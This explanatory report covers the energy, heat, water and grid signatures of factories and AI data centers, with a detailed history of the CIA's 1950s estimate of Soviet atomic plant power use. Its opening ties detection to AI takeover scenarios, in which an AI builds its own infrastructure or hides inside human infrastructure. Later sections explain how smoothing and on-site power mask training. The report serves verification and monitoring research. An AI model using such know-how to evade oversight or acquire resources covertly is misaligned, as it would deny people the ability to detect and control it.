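# Energy, heat and emission signatures of factories, chip plants and data centers

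## What traces do large industrial and computing sites leave?

Outsiders may be able to notice a large physical expansion from its energy use and waste. Factories, chip plants and data centers (buildings that house large numbers of networked computers) all use electricity and give off heat. Many also release exhaust gases or waste water, and most emit some light at night. A physical trace that someone outside the site can measure is usually called a signature. Intelligence agencies were analyzing industrial signatures in the 1950s, and civilian researchers now do much the same with commercial satellite images and building permits.

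Some arguments about advanced AI depend on whether large industrial and computing sites can be detected. An AI that intended to operate without people would need its own power plants, mines and chip factories, and a forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, assumes that others would see a conventional buildup of this kind and attack it before it was finished. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that an AI could use existing human infrastructure for as long as it needed to, in which case there might be no separate expansion to see. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI systems that can sustain themselves without human labor are more likely than not within ten years,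 while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within twenty. Detection also matters to governments that might sign a treaty limiting AI, because they would worry about undeclared data centers on the other side. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise such governments to track the chips themselves, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect.

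### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, and a site's load is the power it draws at a given moment. The megawatt (MW, a million watts) and the gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) are convenient units for large sites. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 100 MW all year (8,760 hours) uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

People often confuse energy with power. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of energy a year. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, divides that by the hours in a year to get an average power of about 1 GW. The city's peak is higher, about 1.7 GW according to Ostrovsky in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, because a city's demand varies between day and night and between seasons. Smelters and many data centers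 draw nearly constant power, so their average load is much closer to their peak.

Most of the traces exist because energy is conserved, so whatever energy a site takes in must leave again or stay there in some form. Computers retain almost none of it. Electrical resistance in their transistors and wires turns it into heat, and the stored bits hold a negligible amount. The motion of fans and pumps also ends as heat, through friction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore gives the same figure for electricity drawn and heat released, about 10 MW each for a site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

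An aluminium smelter turns only part of its electricity into heat and stores the rest in the metal as chemical energy. The Tomago smelter in New South Wales produces 590,000 tonnes of metal a year, according to Argus Media's *Australia bails out Tomago Al smelter for $1.77bn* (2026), and uses 8.3 to 8.5 million megawatt-hours to do it, according to *Albanese flags long term power talks for Tomago* (2025). That comes to roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. By the standard heats of formation, turning aluminium oxide and carbon into aluminium and carbon dioxide takes at least about 5.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of metal, so something like 40% of Tomago's electricity is stored in the aluminium and the remaining 60% becomes heat. At a load of about 950 MW, the smelter releases perhaps 570 MW of heat, while a data center drawing the same power would release all 950 MW.

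### How large is large?

| Site | Power |
|---|---|
| Data center with 10,000 H100 chips | about 10 MW |
| Large chip plant | on the order of 100 MW |
| Tomago aluminium smelter | about 950 MW, nearly constant |
| AI campus of the largest current class | 1,000 MW and up |
| Seattle | about 1,000 MW on average, 1,700 MW at peak |
| New York City | 11,000 MW at peak |

The chip plant figure is the least precise in the table because plants vary widely in size and in the generation of chip they make. The Tomago smelter, which RenewEconomy (2026) describes as Australia's biggest electricity user, accounts for 10 to 12% of electricity demand in New South Wales. The largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, now draws more power than Tomago. It belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and Epoch AI puts its computing equipment alone at 1,246 MW.

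Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Ostrovsky puts the average draw of all American industry in 2025 at 120 GW, so a new 1 GW site, though an enormous load for the local utility, adds less than 1% to that figure and is hard to see in a national total.

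### Which power, and how much computing?

Statements about the size of a data center often don't specify whether the figure is IT power or facility power. IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. Facility power covers the entire site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 1,000 MW of IT power draws 1,300 MW in all.

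PUE comes in two versions. The ordinary one compares energy use over a period, such as a year. Peak PUE compares capacities and tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is better evidence. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025. The 99 sites in the database have 20.4 GW of facility power for 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

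Chips account for a smaller share of a data center's power use than one might guess. An H100 uses 700 watts (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), but its server's ordinary processors and memory also draw power, as do the switches and other machines that connect and manage the servers. Where server data sheets are lacking, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to estimate IT power. For an H100 that gives about 1.2 kilowatts, and a PUE of 1.3 raises it to about 1.6. By this estimate 10,000 H100s need about 16 MW, so the round figure of 10 MW is low but the right order of magnitude.

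Because chips differ, computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The unit measures speed, and the power required per unit varies. Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts of IT power for each. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, or nearly 1,270 watts each. An outsider who measured the power at both sites perfectly could still be off by half when comparing their computing capacity. As chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing leaves a smaller trace.

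### From the power line to the open air

Electricity enters the first Colossus site in Memphis, an older neighbor of Colossus 2, through substations, which lower the voltage and distribute the power. These are visible in satellite images, where an American substation looks like a gray lot with steel frames and boxy transformers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts three at Colossus. The local utility had marked two of them on a public satellite image, one at 8 MW and another, not yet in service, at 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the 150 MW one, which suggested that it would also supply 150 MW. This roughly matched the utility's later report that it was supplying 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation, and expected to add another 150 MW in autumn 2025.

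A site's substation shows how much power it could draw, but satellites cannot measure its actual load, which the utility's meters record. The transmission lines leading to the site are easier to see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power needs are comparable to those of large data centers, and judges it unlikely that any large data center today runs on buried lines.

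Colossus also generates electricity on site with natural gas turbines. This electricity doesn't have to pass through the public grid, so the utility's figures can omit it. The turbines have round exhaust stacks that are visible from above, and they emit nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate lung disease. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers, working for TIME magazine, found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus after the turbines arrived. Rows of container-like backup generators, usually diesel, also stand near the main building, but they emit very little unless they are running.

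Electricity used inside the building becomes heat, which has to leave the building. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes their heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Operators need this system because they pack the chips so tightly that a single rack, about the footprint of a refrigerator, can use over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI thinks that at this density the cooling equipment has to stand outside, where it is easy to see.

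Colossus uses both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. The chillers work like refrigerators, with fans that blow outside air across hot coils. The towers expose warm water to the air and let some of it evaporate. A chiller produces warm air and warm metal, while a tower releases much of its heat in water vapor, which leaves less hot surface for a satellite to measure. However, the tower's water use also leaves a trace. Evaporating a tonne of water carries off about 0.68 megawatt-hours of heat, so towers that shed 100 MW by evaporation alone would lose nearly 150 tonnes an hour. The site needs a supply to replace that water, and the minerals left behind build up until the operator drains some of the remaining water as waste.

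Light is the least informative trace. Computers do not need lighting and data halls have few windows, so most of the light visible at night comes from parking lots, access roads and construction floodlights. It therefore tracks people and construction more closely than computing.

### Finding a site and understanding it

People who say data centers are easy to spot may mean any of five things: finding a site nobody has pointed out, identifying its type, measuring its size, telling whether it is running, or working out what it is for. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

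Finding a data center is harder than the finished satellite images suggest. Epoch AI begins mostly with company announcements, news stories and existing databases. In one case, the researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is missing because the project gives priority to large and recent sites, not because it is hidden.

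An analyst who knows a site's location can usually identify its type. Warehouses are large, flat buildings like data centers, but they have truck bays along their edges. A modern AI data center is recognizable by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Even some large sites are exceptions, such as those using Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

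Analysts can estimate a site's size from its substations, as at Colossus, from permits, or by counting cooling units, though the count gives only an approximate figure. It is harder to tell whether the machines are on, because a finished hall looks much the same busy or idle, and the cars outside show only that staff came to work. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than for discovering sites or watching them operate. Thermal images from drones can help, and Epoch AI sometimes uses them to tell when a data center has started up.

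Physical traces do not reveal what a site's computing is used for. A megawatt used to train an AI model produces the same heat as one used to mine cryptocurrency. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or what share of it they use, because companies often keep their rental deals secret.

### False alarms, missed detections and base rates

Anyone watching for an unusual buildup can raise a false alarm over an ordinary site or trend, or miss what they are looking for. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how both errors could occur in a standoff where the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects if they get too far ahead. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing program and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead,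 which could lead to an unprovoked attack and then retaliation. Or American agencies might fail to notice that Chinese developers had adopted a powerful new model design, and not respond in time. Such a design need not use any extra electricity, so monitoring power lines could miss it.

If monitors flag sites on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer real cases but make more false accusations.

The number of innocent sites a test flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of candidate sites that are of the kind being sought. Suppose the search is for a secret AI data center that draws a constant 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. They add 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Factories that never shut down are candidates too.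 If only one or two of all these sites are secret AI projects, even a test that rarely errs will mostly flag innocent sites.

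## What can electricity supply and use reveal?

In the 1950s the CIA tried to work out how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making, partly by estimating how much electricity its atomic plants used. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt, describes this effort for three sites in the Urals. Kyshtym made plutonium, Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura held an unidentified atomic facility. The agency already knew roughly where the sites were, but not how much power each received.

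The Soviets classified almost everything about electricity in the Urals, had censors review all published articles, and severely restricted travel. The only serious studies of the whole network that the Americans had were two intelligence reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

### The Urals estimate

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations covered the wall. Tape hid the names and meters, and the edges of the board were outside the frame. Reeves had never seen a Russian control room and did not know what the symbols meant. He doubted that anyone could read the diagram, but Lowenhaupt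 badgered him about it for days.

Reeves made his breakthrough when he recognized a long panel in the lower left corner as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Its transmission lines were connected in the same way as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He could then follow the lines using Soviet publications, which had mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a "South Substation" serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. (A higher-voltage line can generally carry more power.) If he had matched the panels correctly, certain dots on the power station panels should stand for generators. The South Urals panel had eight of these dots and the Mid-Urals panel had five, matching the numbers of generators that a British delegation had reported in 1957.

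Reeves could now tell that the board covered the whole region, with south to the right and east at the top. He guessed the positions of the atomic sites from large substations that no city needed. The Soviet press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. A book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance from Nizhnyaya Tura along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. The censors had allowed the line's true length to be published alongside a false destination.

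Photographs from camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union filled in other parts of the map. On one stretch, the width of the cut through the forest suggested two 110-kilovolt lines side by side. Another balloon had photographed the 220-kilovolt route bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, which meant that the nine-generator power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two atomic sites. Reeves also found a second copy of the magazine picture that showed slightly more at the top, and from it he inferred a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

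The work took about eight months. By his later count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. In April 1959 he estimated that seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk with 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for the Kyshtym reactor and up to 100 MW for the unidentified complex at Nizhnyaya Tura.

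Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, but clouds hid Kyshtym. Detailed study of the pictures showed that the figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high, so the plant was probably using a little over 900 MW. Nizhnyaya Tura turned out to make and store nuclear weapons, which Reeves could not have learned from its electricity use.

The result is remarkable, but the check was a second estimate from photographs, not a meter reading. Lowenhaupt was also Reeves's collaborator, and he notes that intelligence analysts seldom get such confirmation. We can't tell from one success how often such estimates are wrong.

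### Tracing lines and subtracting ordinary use

Reeves's calculation rests on the fact that power entering any part of a grid has to leave it again. For a site on the grid:

site load = power from the stations feeding it + power arriving from elsewhere − power passed on to other users − losses in the lines.

At Nizhnyaya Tura he could identify the generators and show that their 220-kilovolt lines served no large city on the way, so most of the power could not have gone elsewhere. Around Sverdlovsk, where lines looped through many towns and factories, the same equation had far more unknowns. He could have tried to add up the transformers at each substation instead, but he wasn't sure whether the dots there stood for transformers or switches. The U-2 pictures later showed they were switches.

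Economists elsewhere in the CIA were working on the same question by estimating how much electricity the region generated in a year, subtracting what towns, railways and ordinary industry used, and attributing the rest to the atomic plants. Reeves counted power in megawatts, but the economists counted energy in kilowatt-hours because most industry runs at varying loads, so only a total over time makes sense for it. Managers doubted that the two methods, even combined, would ever give reliable figures.

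Subtraction can be done without a map of the power lines, but it requires a good estimate of all other electricity use in the region. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. Reeves's three sites total at most 1,250 MW, less than a fifth of that. If the economists had estimated ordinary use at 5,000 MW and been right to within 10 percent, the error could have been as large as 500 MW, which is half the load of Verkh Neyvinsk and twice the combined load of the other two sites. Any error in the estimate of ordinary use carries over into the residual, where it cannot be distinguished from the load of a secret plant.

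The same 1961 report includes a residual that analysts could not explain. On request, the center's analysts searched satellite photographs of the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for the large amount of power available there. They found nothing significant in the areas free of cloud. The power could have been going to a hidden plant or a plant under the clouds, or it could have been spare capacity in a region that was building power stations quickly, with another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. The analysts also found two probable 110-kilovolt lines running into a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti, where available maps showed no industry that would need them. There was some evidence of a chemical plant nearby. The lines didn't establish what was there, but they gave the analysts a place to look, which a regional total could not have done.

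The CIA eventually combined the methods. Reeves and the economists took another year to produce a full history of the power supply to the Urals atomic sites from 1947 to 1957.

Someone using Reeves's method on a modern data center would also have to allow for unused capacity. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had cleared 7,502 MW of large loads to connect, according to its *Monthly Operational Overview August 2025* (2025). The highest use it observed that month, totaled across those loads, was 3,694 MW. An analyst who relied only on the capacity of the new lines would have overestimated use by about a factor of two. Use at Verkh Neyvinsk was easier to estimate because a uranium enrichment plant of its type ran day and night near full power. On-site generation, as at Colossus, would instead cause an underestimate.

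### From electricity to enriched uranium

The CIA cared about the electricity because, as Lowenhaupt explains, a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to the power it consumed. For uranium, this followed from how gaseous diffusion works. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A gaseous diffusion plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumps it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. The two kinds of molecule have molecular weights of 349 and 352, so a single pass can enrich the uranium by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043.

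Each pass gains only 0.43 percent, so a plant needs thousands of passes to reach weapons grade and has to compress the gas again for each one. The compressors use nearly all the plant's electricity. A plant that does twice as much separation needs about twice as much compression and power.

Engineers measure the amount of separation in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the quantity of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. Diffusion plants typically need about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Gas centrifuges, which spin the uranium gas at very high speed so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, need about 50, or roughly 1/48 as much. They use less electricity because they achieve much more separation in each pass and because a rotor spinning in a vacuum takes little power to keep going.

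At 1,000 MW all year, Verkh Neyvinsk would have used 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 3.65 million SWU at the typical diffusion figure. Centrifuges could do the same work on about 21 MW. The difference matters even more for a small program. Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a common yardstick for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. Doing that work over a year requires 1.4 MW with diffusion but only 29 kilowatts with centrifuges, roughly what two dozen American homes use. The Soviet Union began running centrifuges on an industrial scale at Verkh Neyvinsk in the early 1960s, a few years after Reeves's estimate.

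A centrifuge plant's output still depends on its power use, but an analyst now has to know which technology a plant uses before estimating output from power. Getting the technology wrong changes the estimate by a factor of 48. The difference in chip efficiency between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

Even when a plant's technology is correctly identified, its power draw at one moment doesn't show how much it has produced in total. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how a U-2 photographed a diffusion plant near Tomsk in Siberia in August 1957. The plant was about one-sixth the size of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 MW, so scaling by size alone would put its draw at around 330 MW. The photographs could not show how long the plant had been running, but the following spring the CIA got many of the dates from a defector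 who had served in a military construction brigade there.

### How load varies over a day

Meter readings taken over time show how a site's electricity use varies. This pattern, called the load shape, can help distinguish sites that draw the same average power. For example, an office building uses most of its electricity during working hours, while a smelter needs power all night to keep its metal molten.

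| Site | Over a day | Over seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Office building | High in working hours, low at night | Mostly smooth |
| Aluminium smelter | Nearly flat | Mostly smooth |
| Chip plant | Nearly flat | Mostly smooth |
| Bitcoin mine | Flat until electricity gets expensive, then a steep drop | Smooth, but can ramp fast |
| Data storage | Nearly flat | Smooth |
| Cloud computing | Rises and falls with the region's demand | Mostly smooth |
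| AI training | High for hours or days, with sudden stops | Regular swings unless smoothed |
| AI inference | Varies with users' requests | Bursts that partly cancel out |

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, is the best recent overview. It presents an analysis of Texas data centers by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, which found that load was nearly steady at storage sites but rose and fell daily with demand on the wider grid at cloud computing sites. The expectation that smelters and chip plants have a flat load is based on how they work. Meier and colleagues rate electrochemical refining and chip fabrication tools among the hardest industrial processes to interrupt, because refining often needs consistent operation and chip tools often need very clean power.

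A flat load is a poor way to identify an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten list telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses, paper mills and chemical plants among the other customers with high, continuous use. Smaller clusters are even harder to identify. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips draws about 1 MW, similar to a large hospital or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. A cluster of 100 chips draws about 100 kW, and the United States has millions of commercial customers in that range.

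Bitcoin mines are easier to tell apart from ordinary data centers because their power use responds to prices. A miner makes money only while the coins are worth more than the electricity, and in Texas many miners also get paid to cut their use when the grid is short of power. According to Meier and colleagues, some miners prefer to cut no more than 80 percent of their load but can cut 95 percent if necessary. An ordinary data center earns far more from its computers than it could save by turning them off. If two sites both normally draw a steady 100 MW and one drops to 10 MW whenever the electricity price spikes, that one is probably the mine.

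AI developers may blur this distinction. In a small demonstration in Phoenix, Arizona, Emerald AI, Nvidia and a local utility reduced the power use of a group of AI chips by pausing jobs and slowing the chips down. Training jobs can be interrupted this way because no customer is waiting for an immediate answer. More utilities are asking large customers for such flexibility, and as AI sites provide it, their hourly electricity records could look more like a mine's.

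### Power swings during AI training

Training a large AI model makes the chips' power draw rise and fall repeatedly. Each chip processes a portion of the data, then all of them stop to exchange results before any can continue. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from large training jobs at Microsoft. A chip can draw nearly its full rated power during the calculation phase and fall close to its idle level during the exchange. Depending on the job, the cycle repeats as often as once a second or faster, or as rarely as once every few tens of seconds.

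For an H100, the drop is about 80 percent and nearly instantaneous, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on hardware for smoothing such swings. The power draw of a job on 50,000 of these chips, each rated at 700 watts, would therefore swing by about 28 MW. Using the earlier estimate of 1.6 kilowatts of site power per H100, the whole site draws about 80 MW. Its load would fall by roughly 35 percent each time, because the other equipment and the cooling keep running. The remaining 65 percent agrees well with Meier and colleagues, who put the baseline of AI training sites at 60 to 70 percent of their peak demand.

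The swings are large because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt in step, the site varies by 10 MW. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so it is 100 times 1 kilowatt, or 0.1 MW.

Sources appear to disagree about how inference, the running of a finished AI model to answer requests, affects power use. Meier and colleagues describe drops of as much as 80 to 90 percent in under a second. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training causes repeated fluctuations across an entire facility, while inference does not produce similar patterns. Both are probably right, because requests from different users arrive at different times, so power use can swing sharply in one group of chips while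 the site's total stays fairly steady. Meier and colleagues also warn that the pattern at the grid connection can differ from that of a single rack.

Chips can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds, but Choukse and colleagues explain that power supplies inside the racks usually absorb these peaks, so a meter at the edge of the site would not normally record them. This calls for caution about a claim by Drew Baglino, whose company makes power equipment for AI data centers. He told Fortune in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW for a split second. The slower swings between calculation and communication are a much more reliable signature.

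Choukse and colleagues broke down their power record into its component frequencies and found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Few other large loads vary so regularly. Electric arc furnaces, used to melt scrap steel, also cause big swings within seconds, but these are irregular because the arc jumps around in the melting metal.

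An ordinary electricity record would not show any of this, because utilities typically compare planned and actual use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and a one-second cycle averaged over 15 minutes is a flat line. An instrument needs to take more than six readings a second to follow a 3-hertz cycle. A coarser record might show longer interruptions. If one machine fails, the entire job may stop, reconfigure itself and restart, which Meier and colleagues say can happen tens of times a day. They also warn that when a job is spread over several data centers, a failure at one can make the others pause too. Someone with records from all of them could infer from the shared pauses that the sites were training the same model.

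A very large training run may be detectable even without access to the site's meter. In January 2019 a malfunctioning power plant in Florida produced a swing of about 200 MW, and instruments across the eastern American grid recorded the resulting oscillation. Researchers at the University of Tennessee operate a network of sensors that detect such disturbances from ordinary wall outlets. A gigawatt site with unsmoothed swings of 35 percent would be a stronger source than the Florida plant. But locating the source of an oscillation would require good measurements at many points in the country concerned.

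### Why the swings may disappear

Grid operators want to eliminate these swings in load. Swings that match the natural frequency at which a turbine shaft twists or power oscillates between regions can build up and damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues describe limits that utilities may impose on how quickly a load can change and how much it can vary at sensitive frequencies, for instance between 0.1 and 20 hertz.

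Developers can meet such limits by running filler work on the chips. The Microsoft team wrote a program called Firefly that detects when a chip's activity is about to drop and runs unneeded matrix multiplications on it until the real work resumes. It can keep a chip at up to 100 percent of its rated power, and it slows training by less than 5 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another filler program, which the company has used on real training jobs. Firmware can also enforce a minimum power level in the chip itself.

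Energy storage can smooth a site's power draw without deliberately wasting electricity. The prototype in *EasyRider* turned an 80 percent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds. Storage is well suited to short gaps because covering a 28 MW drop for one second takes less than 8 kilowatt-hours, while covering it for an hour takes 28,000. A site with modest storage would therefore no longer show regular one-second power swings, but could still show the long pauses when a job fails.

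An operator that smooths its load to protect the grid also removes the beat, the feature that best distinguishes AI training from other steady uses, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Someone who did want to hide training could buy the same equipment. So although the beat is good evidence of training, its absence is very weak evidence against it.

### Disturbances on the grid

Grid disturbances have also revealed large computing sites. Their equipment tolerates only a narrow range of voltages, so when the voltage dips too far, many sites switch to batteries and generators within a fraction of a second. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, with repeated automatic attempts to put the line back into service, caused about 1,500 MW of data-center load to disconnect from the grid in this way.

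NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), a paper from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, refers to numerous such losses of computing load since 2022, which planning studies had not predicted. Utilities knew how much electricity these customers bought, but not how the customers would respond to a disturbance on the grid.

Some sites have also made the grid oscillate. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a case in Virginia in June 2022 at 14.7 hertz and one in Texas in October 2024 at 23 hertz, with power swinging by up to 50 MW. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, 2026) reproduced such an event in a simulation that closely matched the recorded data. Both frequencies are well above the 0.2 to 3 hertz of AI training, and the oscillations had different causes. In Virginia they came from the controls of backup power systems, and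 in Texas from server power supplies with outdated firmware. An oscillation like this can reveal a large block of electronics but not what the computers are calculating, because the same faulty power supplies would malfunction under any workload.

Disconnection during a fault is also ambiguous. Bitcoin mines in Texas have repeatedly disconnected together, but slides from NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) also list three Texas events between 2023 and 2025 that each involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors. A sudden loss of load narrows down the type of equipment at a site, but an analyst would need other evidence to determine what the site does.

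### Who has the meter data?

The local utility normally has the most detailed record of how much power a site buys, and the site's owner can measure what happens inside. Regional grid operators see part of this. ERCOT, for example, can tell how much of the load it has approved is running. But its presentation at the NERC conference listed the type of some large projects as unidentified, although ERCOT expected most of them to be data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The public sees much less, since data center owners rarely disclose load profiles.

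Grid authorities are trying to fill some of the gaps. In May 2026 NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) told planners to collect each computing site's expected minimum and maximum load, its fastest rate of change and its purpose. The purpose categories separate AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and conventional computing. A change of purpose, such as turning a bitcoin mine into an AI training site, should prompt a new review. The document also told transmission owners to install recorders fast enough to capture disturbances. Companies had to report their progress by August, but NERC cannot penalize anyone for ignoring these strong recommendations.

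The urgency suggests that many operators could see little of what large loads were doing, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) reports that they cannot be sure of seeing how these loads behave. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions load reductions and oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. The recorders are meant to keep the power supply reliable, but they would also capture the regular power swings of a training run that has not been smoothed.

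National statistics are even less direct. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) published the count of 137 cryptocurrency mines mentioned earlier. It had no set of meter readings to work from, so it compiled the list facility by facility. It could find the power capacity of only 101 mines, so the total of 10,275 MW leaves out the other 36.

The agency also made a separate, top-down estimate of mining's electricity use. Bitcoin's public ledger lets anyone infer the combined computing speed of the world's miners. Researchers at the University of Cambridge use that speed and the efficiency of mining machines to estimate worldwide electricity use, and the EIA applied an estimate of the American share. It concluded that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. The range is wide even with public data on the miners' combined speed, and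 AI companies publish no equivalent running total.

The EIA then ordered miners to answer a survey about their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. For data centers in general, the most widely used estimate of American electricity use, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was 176 million megawatt-hours in 2023. The laboratory based it largely on the number of machines installed and the power each type uses, so it cannot reveal an individual site.

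Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year, though it publishes only totals. A hidden site would not report. To find one from its electricity use, an inspector would need the utility's customer records, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this takes the utility's cooperation. The utility is unlikely to cooperate if its country's government is hiding the site.

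## How early do grid requests, permits and construction show a project?

Meter readings exist only once a site is running, but outsiders can sometimes see a project years earlier, as the developer requests a grid connection, gets permits, clears land and puts up buildings. The grid request comes first and is the least reliable of these signs.

### Asking for power

To get electricity, the developer of a data center or smelter has to file an interconnection request, not just open an account with the local utility as a household would, because the load might overload lines and transformers many miles away. Engineers then add the load to a computer model of the grid to find out what they would have to upgrade.

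Texas is a well-documented example. ERCOT (2026) defines a large user as a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW. The developer of such a site applies to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines. Until summer 2026, the utility studied each request separately and ERCOT reviewed the result. Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, explains in *Large Load Development* that there were too many requests for this to work. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a new process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies competing projects together.

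*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate, gives a timetable for the study from July 2026 to April 2027. Developers in the study will then learn how many megawatts they can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer who qualified in July therefore waits about nine months for an answer, and a site that needs a new share of the grid's capacity gets that power in 2028 at the earliest.

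Applicants must supply a model of how their equipment would behave during a grid disturbance and put up financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT also checks a sample of applicants for proof that their projects are serious, such as purchase orders for equipment, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site. The forms on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page cover affiliated companies and any power plant that will share the site's connection.

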